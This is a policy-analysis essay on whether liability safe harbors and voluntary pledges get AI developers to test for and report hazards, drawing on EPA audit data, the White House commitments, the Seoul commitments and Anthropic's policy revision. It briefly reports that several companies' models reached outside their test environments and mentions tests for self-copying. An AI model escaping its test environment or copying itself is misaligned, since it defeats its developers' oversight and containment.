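Opponents of liability relief have a good reply to this example, that the law could instead make it more expensive not to test. If an undiscovered hazard added more than 15 to the developer's expected liability, not testing would cost it more than 3 on average, and it would test without any protection. Pfaff and Sanchirico's main solution does this by setting higher fines for companies that haven't investigated than for companies that have, so that both expect to pay for exactly the harm they do. A company then has no reason to avoid investigating or to leave a serious hazard in place once it has found one.

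The regulator usually can't see how hard a company investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on how the regulator found the violation. In their numerical example, the chance of detection is again 30% with an investigation and 15% without. Revealing documents lead to 70% of the detections at companies that investigated and 20% at those that didn't. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when such documents turn up and eight times the harm when they don't, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The paper gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require one and a third.)

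This resembles use protection, except for the very large fine in the second case. Without that fine, use protection encourages testing but does less to make developers fix what they find. No AI developer could pay eight times the harm from a hazard that could kill thousands of people, so the scheme would work only for smaller hazards.

### How much should a developer that reports still pay?

A safe harbor that let developers off entirely whenever they reported a hazard would weaken their incentive to avoid causing one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to avoid this. A violator with a 10% chance of paying a fine of 100 expects to pay 10 on average. If it can confess and pay 10, or very slightly less, it will confess, and breaking the rules will be about as unattractive as before. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't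 have to investigate violators who confess.

A self-reporting scheme can't make up for weak enforcement. Violators confess only to avoid the risk of getting caught, so the regulator still has to investigate everyone who doesn't confess. If that risk is 1% instead of 10%, violators will confess only if the penalty for confessing is at most 1% of the penalty for getting caught, and a penalty that small won't deter many violations.

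In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have done, while an AI developer may have to run an expensive test to learn whether it has created a hazard. Raising the payment for a reported hazard discourages developers from creating hazards, but also from looking for them. In the testing example, a developer that had to pay 4 when it reported a hazard would still gain 0.2 on average from testing. Reduced liability can therefore preserve some deterrence while leaving developers a reason to test, so the argument for a safe harbor doesn't require full immunity.

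Protection should also depend on fixing the hazard. Suppose the 10 that the developer gains from a repair consists of 12 saved in damages to future victims and 3 saved in lost business, minus the repair's cost of 5. If reporting alone removes liability for those damages, the repair still costs 5 but saves only 3. The developer then does best to run the test, report the hazard and leave it unfixed, which brings an average gain of 1.4, compared with 1 if it makes the repair. The government receives a report, but people are still in danger, and future victims can no longer claim compensation.

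### What companies told the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar bargain since 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rules and a punitive part, which the agency calls the "gravity" component. The company always pays back the savings. The agency waives the whole punitive part if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days (10 days before a 2000 revision), corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates with the agency. A company that finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part.

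In May 2000 the agency announced that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examines these disclosures. An agency newsletter had highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities, but 511 of them were one telephone company's failure to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

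To find out whether this was typical, they collected the agency's records of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They compared these with violations the agency found through ordinary enforcement in the same years, in more than 17,000 administrative cases and about 1,000 civil court cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations and 17.0% of those found through ordinary enforcement. Companies rarely disclosed that they had released something harmful.

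A paperwork violation can be serious, for example if a fire department doesn't know that a warehouse is full of toxic chemicals, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines, using the amounts proposed before any reduction for disclosure. The average was $5,674 per self-disclosed violation, $17,800 per violation in the administrative cases and $527,236 in the civil cases. Self-disclosed violations also drew lower average fines than administrative ones under almost every law, so the gap isn't just due to companies disclosing under laws with smaller penalties. A large share of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, but counting those as zero didn't change the conclusion.

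*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found a similar pattern in a later period, which makes it less likely that these early cases were unusual. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations were found in other ways. The disclosing companies were larger and more likely to have committed reporting violations. The paper found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, which counts against Kaplow and Shavell's theory that violators confess because they fear detection.

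### Why the serious violations stayed hidden

The policy's rules probably explain some of the gap. They exclude repeated violations and violations that have caused or may cause serious harm, so companies with the most alarming discoveries couldn't expect any reduction.

Another explanation is that the agency waives only the punitive part of the fine, so a company that discloses still has to hand over what it saved by breaking the rules. If the company has a 10% chance of getting caught, disclosing saves it money only when the punitive part is more than 90% of the total. Otherwise, the savings it hands over exceed the fine it can expect if it keeps quiet. For the telephone company's batteries, the punitive part was $2.38 million and the savings from not filing the notices were only $52,264, so disclosure spared it 98% of the fine. A factory that had saved millions by not installing pollution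 controls would still have to pay back those millions. Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown of the fine for only a handful of cases, so they couldn't test this explanation properly.

They also suggest lawsuits as a possible cause. The policy protects companies from the agency's punitive fines but not from private suits, and a company that admits to polluting a river probably gives its neighbors a better case than one that admits to filing a form late. Some companies may also have disclosed minor violations to distract the agency from major ones, but no one can tell from the records how often this happened.

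Companies may also have audited themselves, found serious violations and fixed them without telling anyone. The agency's records don't include undisclosed audits, so they can't show whether the policy made companies look harder for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a regulator might well count a secret fix as a success. For AI, it would be only a partial success, because fixing a dangerous capability quietly protects the developer's own users, but other developers may have the same problem and not know it.

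According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the agency formally evaluated the policy only once, in a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had already disclosed violations. These companies were generally pleased with the policy.

### Whether the companies that disclosed got better

A company that disclosed only paperwork violations might still have been running a serious audit. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether disclosure was a sign of serious auditing. They studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and asked whether those that used the Audit Policy went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and whether regulators inspected them less often.

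They reasoned that admitting to a violation is a more informative signal than adopting a code of conduct or joining most voluntary environmental programs, because those steps require little of a company. A company that discloses a violation exposes itself to the regulator and commits to regular monitoring, and a company with something to hide should be less willing to do either.

On average, facilities that disclosed and committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases afterwards, and regulators eased their scrutiny. When Toffel and Short divided the facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and no such evidence among those with more problematic ones. In the later journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) report that disclosing firms improved both their compliance and environmental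 performance, and conclude that regulators were justified in shifting their attention elsewhere.

These findings are compatible with those of Pfaff and Sanchirico, who examined the violations that companies disclosed, while Toffel and Short examined how facilities behaved afterwards. A plant manager who sets up an audit may find and disclose an unfiled form, then use the same audit to notice a failing valve before it leaks. The agency learns only about the form, but the plant still gets safer. If most companies had been disclosing minor violations to hide major ones, Toffel and Short probably wouldn't have found an average improvement, although some companies could still have been hiding major violations this way.

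The Audit Policy seems to have been poor at informing the government about serious hazards and better at identifying or improving companies that were already fairly good. It's hard to say how much of the later improvement the policy caused, because the managers who chose to disclose may have been about to take pollution more seriously anyway. A regulator can decide where to send its inspectors without knowing this, but a legislature needs to know it when deciding whether to give up penalties in exchange for better behavior.

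Clean records are harder to distinguish from problematic ones in AI than in air pollution. Air regulators had years of inspections showing which facilities had good records before they disclosed anything. A regulator of AI developers would have only a few incidents and whatever the companies had chosen to publish, so it might trust a developer whose disclosure meant very little as much as one with a good record.

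Continued inspection also seems to matter. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short says that firms that commit to policing themselves comply better under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them. A regulator that rewarded safe harbor members by no longer inspecting them might therefore remove one reason they behave well.

### The 2015 cybersecurity act

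The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats, though that protection is now only temporary. Supporters of an AI safe harbor could reasonably see the law as a model.

But much of what companies share about cyber threats is about someone else's wrongdoing. A bank might share the internet address that an attack came from, or a sample of the attackers' code. This helps other banks and reveals little about whether the first bank was careless. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability describes a fault in its own product. A law that protected only the act of sharing would leave most of the extra 20 in the testing example in place. Heavy use of the cybersecurity act would therefore be weak evidence that a similar law would get AI developers to test more or to report their worst results.

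### What carries over to AI

The EPA's Audit Policy would need considerable changes before it suited AI developers. The agency can offer to waive fines because the companies it deals with have broken rules. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its model often hasn't broken any rule, so it has no fine to waive and worries mainly about lawsuits, which the policy doesn't cover. The policy's exclusion for serious harm would also rule out the pathogen finding that the government most wants to hear about. A safe harbor for AI would have to cover potentially catastrophic hazards, at least where nobody has yet been hurt, or developers would probably use it to report only minor problems.

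Correction may be harder too. A company can file a missing form within 60 days, but a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous capability without damaging the rest of the model. It might have to restrict access or withdraw the model. If it has already published the weights, it can't get them back. The law would have to state what counts as a correction in these cases, since a strict deadline could discourage developers from reporting the hazards they don't know how to fix.

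Even with the right legal terms, reporting may make careful developers look bad. Suppose a careful developer finds 4 of the 5 hazards in its model, while a careless developer finds 1 of the 10 in its own. If both report what they find, the careful developer will file four times as many reports even though its model has half as many hazards. A journalist or customer who counts reports will wrongly conclude that the careless developer's model is safer.

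This could undo the effect of the legal protection. In the testing example, a developer with full protection gains 1 from running the test. If bad publicity from a reported hazard cost it more than 5, it would lose money by testing, just as it did when it feared lawsuits. Confidential reports would help, though the public would then learn less. The regulators in Toffel and Short's study seem to have avoided the mistake, since they took disclosure as a reason to inspect a facility less. Customers and investors may respond less favorably to disclosure.

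Developers could also report how much they tested. If the careful developer found its 4 hazards in 200 tests and the careless one found its single hazard in 5, the careful developer has the lower rate of hazards per test, 2% against 20%. But an AI company can generate thousands of easy tests at almost no cost, so a regulator that rewarded a low rate would receive many pointless tests. Details of the testers' skills and methods, which Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report, are harder to inflate. A regulator could learn still more by having someone else test the models and checking what share of the hazards they find were already in the developer's reports. If both sets of tests are equally likely to find any given hazard, the share should be about four in five for the careful developer and one in ten for the careless one.

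## Did the White House commitments separate careful from careless developers?

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised President Biden's White House that they would take precautions with their most powerful AI models. Eight more signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

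The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) has eight commitments. Companies would "red-team" their models, attacking them with help from outside experts to find out what harm the models could do. They would work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, support research on risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

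The commitment to share information comes closest to what a safe harbor for hazard evidence would require, but it bound companies to very little. They had to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards that "can facilitate" sharing information about emerging risks. A company could therefore keep the commitment by joining a forum and telling the other members nothing.

### What signing cost and brought

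The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. Experts at CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank, pointed out this limit at the time. A developer that stayed slightly behind the leaders could sign in July and never build a model that those promises covered.

The September group's terms, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. But companies now had to pay attention to biological and cyber risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only in ways consistent with their contracts.

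Thorough red-teaming is expensive, but a company that skipped it ran little risk, because nobody had the job of checking. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out that the promises were not enforceable. The main legal danger was probably that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would treat a broken public promise as deception. But the promises were so vague that the commission would have had trouble proving a company broke one.

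Companies got good publicity for signing. Biden convened the first seven signatories at the White House, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and he called their commitments "real" and "concrete". Signing may also have made new regulation seem less urgent, although the administration presented the pledges as a step toward binding rules.

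A careless developer therefore had little reason to refuse. It could get the publicity, do only the safety work it had already planned, and describe that work as compliance. The White House also seems to have chosen which companies to ask, so a company may be missing from the list only because it wasn't asked.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, such as whether a company red-teamed its models internally or had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

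The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

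The paper gives three different average scores: 52% in an earlier version, and 53% in the results and 54% in the abstract of the published version. The individual scores add up to 256 points out of 480, which is 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

| Signed | Number of companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | OpenAI, 83% | Inflection, 37% |
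| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | IBM, 53% | Adobe and Stability AI, 37% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13% | Apple, 13% | Apple, 13% |

The individual scores confirm the reported gap between the first two groups. The July 2023 companies earned 145 of their 210 possible points, and the September companies 107 of 240. (The earlier version of the paper puts the second group slightly lower, at 42.5%.)

Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The text lists Palantir among the zeros, but the table of individual scores gives it all three points, which would raise the average to 23%. Removing those points would lower the September group's overall average by only about one percentage point, so the gap between the groups remains either way.

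Some companies may have scored low on weight security out of caution, since publishing every detail of their security would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company publicly satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

The results on sharing information are the most relevant to a safe harbor. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only companies whose published red-teaming covered every risk named in the pledge. Five companies published the results of safety evaluations, while all 16 published their models' capabilities,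 which also helps advertise the models.

### What the scores reveal about signing

Only six of the 16 signatories scored above 60%, and nine scored 50% or more. If signing had attracted only careful developers, most signatories would probably have scored well. A regulator that knew only that a company had signed could not have guessed whether its score would be closer to OpenAI's or Apple's.

This doesn't quite prove that signing was uninformative, because that also depends on how companies that didn't sign would have scored, and Wang and colleagues scored none of them. Signing would be some evidence of care if fewer than about six in 16 non-signers, such as xAI and Mistral AI, scored above 60% on the same 30 indicators. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

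The indicators also fit some companies badly. A company that makes no audio or image models could get all four points for marking AI-generated content, which helps explain why the average on that commitment was 92%. Adding the point for joining the government consortium would bring its total to 17%, more than Apple's, without any safety work. Companies that mostly don't develop models, meanwhile, lost points for not protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should fit each company's business.

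These oddities don't explain the gap between the groups, which widens slightly without the seven indicators on content marking and weight security. The first group then averages 68% and the second 40%.

Wang and colleagues considered whether the first group did better because it had more time. They doubted it, since even the second group had more than 15 months before the cut-off date, and suggested instead that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. (Apple had only five months, which makes its score harder to interpret.)

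Size can't be the whole explanation either. IBM, Nvidia, Adobe, Salesforce and Apple are all much larger than Anthropic and have plenty of staff to write reports, yet they all scored well below it. A company that sells access to its own leading models has more reason to publish safety documents than one that adds AI features to phones or office software, because its customers ask for them and researchers compare them with its rivals' documents. It also employs people who know how to write them. Such a company may be more careful too, but a high score could reflect a habit of publishing as well as care.

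Inflection signed with the first group but scored 37%, the same as the lowest scorers in the second group. The other six companies in the first group all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%. So forum membership predicted a company's score better than its signing date did. This is partly because of how the companies were scored, since belonging to the forum was the main way to earn one of the 30 points, but one point can't account for a difference of 33 percentage points.

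The White House probably decided, at least in part, the order in which companies signed, and it began with the leading developers. If so, a company's signing date is better evidence of the White House's priorities than of the company's care, and the falling averages may not be comparable to the decline in TRUSTe's privacy seal, whose later members were worse than its founders.

### Disclosure and effort

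The companies promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that a company could have kept every other promise without leaving any public evidence. Their scores could therefore be too low for companies that kept their promises without publicizing it.

The scores could also be too high for companies that report their safety work well but do it badly. The indicator for internal red-teaming gives one point whether the work took three months or an afternoon. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, it rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week, and a whistleblower said that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A company can therefore get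 the highest score for disclosure while taking a shortcut that a regulator would want to know about. One rushed test doesn't make OpenAI careless, though, and it may well have done more safety work than most of the other signatories.

Transformer's article, from a year after the first pledges, also shows how little a company had to do to comply. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the magazine that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programs that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but these excluded important problems, such as tricking a model into helping with misuse. He thought that even a program with many such exclusions arguably complied with the pledge. Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the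 pledge mentions this explicitly. (Meta replied that it tests for related abilities in hacking.)

To learn which developers were careful, a regulator would have to see the tests themselves or send someone who could. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports that outsiders can verify, but they don't call for regulators to see the tests. Six months after signing, for example, a company might have to report what it had done about each commitment. Such reports could also help show how much of this work the companies would have done without signing, which the study doesn't establish.

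### The case for pledges as a first step

Supporters of the commitments could fairly object that nobody designed them to separate careful developers from careless ones. The White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that managing AI's risks would require new laws. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called them a small but positive first step.

Several people made a similar case to Transformer, saying that a pledge takes weeks to negotiate while a law can take years, and that a pledge lets policymakers see a rough version of a policy in action before they write it into law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can focus on something other than minimizing their legal risk. The companies' commitments also remained in place when the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order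 on AI, although keeping them was fairly easy because nobody enforced them.

This is a good argument for having made the pledges, but it also implies that their value lay in what governments learned about policies, and perhaps in some extra safety work, rather than in the list of signatories. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

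### The secret testing framework of 2026

President Trump's administration instead tried having the government examine models itself. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary program for companies to give federal agencies access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order covers only models that pass a classified capability threshold, which the National Security Agency sets in consultation with other officials. It expressly doesn't authorize the government to require a license before release.

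A White House official confirmed in August that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day of their briefing, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without an invitation would have trouble deciding whether to join. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public in September.

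This program gives a careless developer a stronger reason to refuse than the other two White House programs do, because a developer can write a misleading report about its model more easily than it can hide a dangerous capability from government experts who have the model for a month. How strong that reason is depends on what the experts test for and what happens if they find something alarming, and outsiders don't know either. If the agencies only tell the developer what they found and let it release the model anyway, a careless developer can join, get free testing and ignore the results.

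A careful developer might also refuse to join because it distrusts the government. The order gives the agencies a role in choosing which trusted partners get early access to a model. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that this could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk and it had sued to overturn the label.

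A refusal is even harder to interpret because the threshold is classified. If a developer doesn't take part, outsiders can't tell whether it refused or its models fell below the threshold. The officials who run the program may be able to tell, so they could learn things about individual companies from it that customers, investors and courts couldn't.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

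On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each company promised four layers of control:

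- internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and keep them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find

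The Accord's outside auditor improves on the 2023 pledges, which included outside experts in red-teaming but had no one check whether a company had kept its promises. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the government receives no hazard evidence from any of the four layers.

Only the companies' reputations enforce the Accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably negotiate what the auditor gets to see.

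The Accord might still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If a model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could ask why its developer had no outside auditor when its competitors had promised to hire one. This might make developers more careful, but it does little to separate the careful from the careless, because the expectation applies whether or not they sign.

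The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't show whether an auditor is any good.

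The invented example from earlier roughly suggests that a careless developer would not have refused to sign. The Accord offers no relief from liability, so a pretender would gain 10 from reputation and lighter oversight and spend 2 on paperwork. If a pretender lost only the 10 when discovered, an auditor would have to catch and expose more than 80% of pretenders to make signing unprofitable. An auditor that the company selects and pays, and that reports in private, is unlikely to expose nearly that many. A company with something to hide might dislike having any auditor, but it could sign in September, enjoy the publicity and choose a lenient one in December.

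Developers didn't need a clean record to sign the White House commitments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments. A developer that looks harder will find more problems, so these disclosures don't necessarily count against the three companies.

Five of the Accord's six signatories also signed the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' scores. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the first group to sign in 2023 but did not sign the Accord, averaged 70%. The scores are two years old, and it isn't clear whether the White House asked either company to sign the Accord. Still, a difference of one percentage point gives a regulator little reason to treat their absence as a sign of carelessness.

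## Did the Seoul commitments separate careful from careless developers?

Companies promised more in Seoul than they had at the White House. In May 2024, sixteen of them, including Amazon, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit there. Four more joined later.

### What the companies promised

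Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce it, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. A company might decide, for example, that it would be intolerable for a model to guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework explaining its thresholds. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

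Keeping the last promise could be extremely expensive, since a leading developer might have to abandon a model after spending a fortune to train it. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach to any of the promises, as long as it published its reasons. Companies would share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". As with the White House commitments, nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept their promises.

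### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out, so the deadline required nothing new of them. An early version of METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which seems to date from within about two months of the deadline, shows eleven companies with frameworks. One was xAI, which had published only a draft and didn't finish it until August 2025. A later version adds NVIDIA.

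| | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| On METR's early list | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| Only on METR's later list | | NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

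IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had not published a framework, and it advised Mistral to publish one.

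So the deadline divided the signatories, which signing alone had not done. The index gives a rough idea of whether it separated the careful ones from the careless. Seven experts graded nine developers for the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Two of the nine had never signed the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of non-signatories for the White House commitments.

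| | Companies | Average score (A is 4.0) | Grades for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and published | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.8 | C+, C+, C+, D+, D− |
| Signed, didn't publish | Z.ai, Mistral | 0.6 | F, F |
| Didn't sign | Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0.7 | F, F |

The two companies that signed and published nothing did about as badly as the two that never signed, so signing alone seems to have been no evidence of care. Publishing a framework was some evidence, since every company without one failed on risk assessment, a grade meant to reflect the tests that developers actually run.

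This comparison covers only nine companies, though, and the experts relied on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. As with Wang and colleagues' scores, a developer that publishes little scores badly whatever it does in private. The Seoul commitments are also one of the index's 37 indicators. xAI has a framework but got an F overall and scored lower than Z.ai, which has none.

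### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a vague document. METR's 2025 review found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft). But the commitments let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk directly, so the other frameworks didn't necessarily breach them.

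Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that no AI company had set out to meet. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more using only existing practices.

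All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul text's requirement that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Here too, a company's documents can understate or overstate what it does. OpenAI scored 10% for its promises to share information with governments and other companies, because its framework didn't specify what it would share. Yet Wang and colleagues had found that it did share non-public information with the US government. On the other side, xAI promised to publish its test results and then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds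 in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, a month later, no longer contained those thresholds. (METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, citing numerical ones that the company "may utilize".)

G42, an Emirati company that doesn't compete with the leading developers, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped write G42's framework. They suggest that a company like this might also do well because it feels less pressure to act on its promises, so it can promise a lot.

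Spence's conditions require a signal to cost careful developers less than careless ones, but a promise to halt can cost the most for a leading developer that means to keep it. Suppose, as an invented example, that halting a model would cost a developer $1 billion. A leading developer that would keep its promise, and has a 50% chance of reaching its threshold without good enough safeguards, has an expected cost of $500 million. A developer far behind the leaders, with a 1% chance, has an expected cost of $10 million. Another leading developer also has a 50% chance but intends to rewrite its framework instead of halting. If the bad publicity would cost it $20 million, its expected cost is also $10 million.

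### Anthropic's revision

The promise to halt became a serious constraint as models improved. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

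Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company might be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

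Anthropic also argued in its policy that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

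*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, mentions another reason, directly relevant to hazard evidence. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The Coors brewery's environmental review had created much the same problem.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls public but not binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It kept its existing safeguards, but now treats many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the commitments in Han and colleagues' model, which took effect only if both developers agreed. In April, Anthropic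 clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though any company can say that.

Critics objected both to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation about the old policy, had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the new reports. They add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

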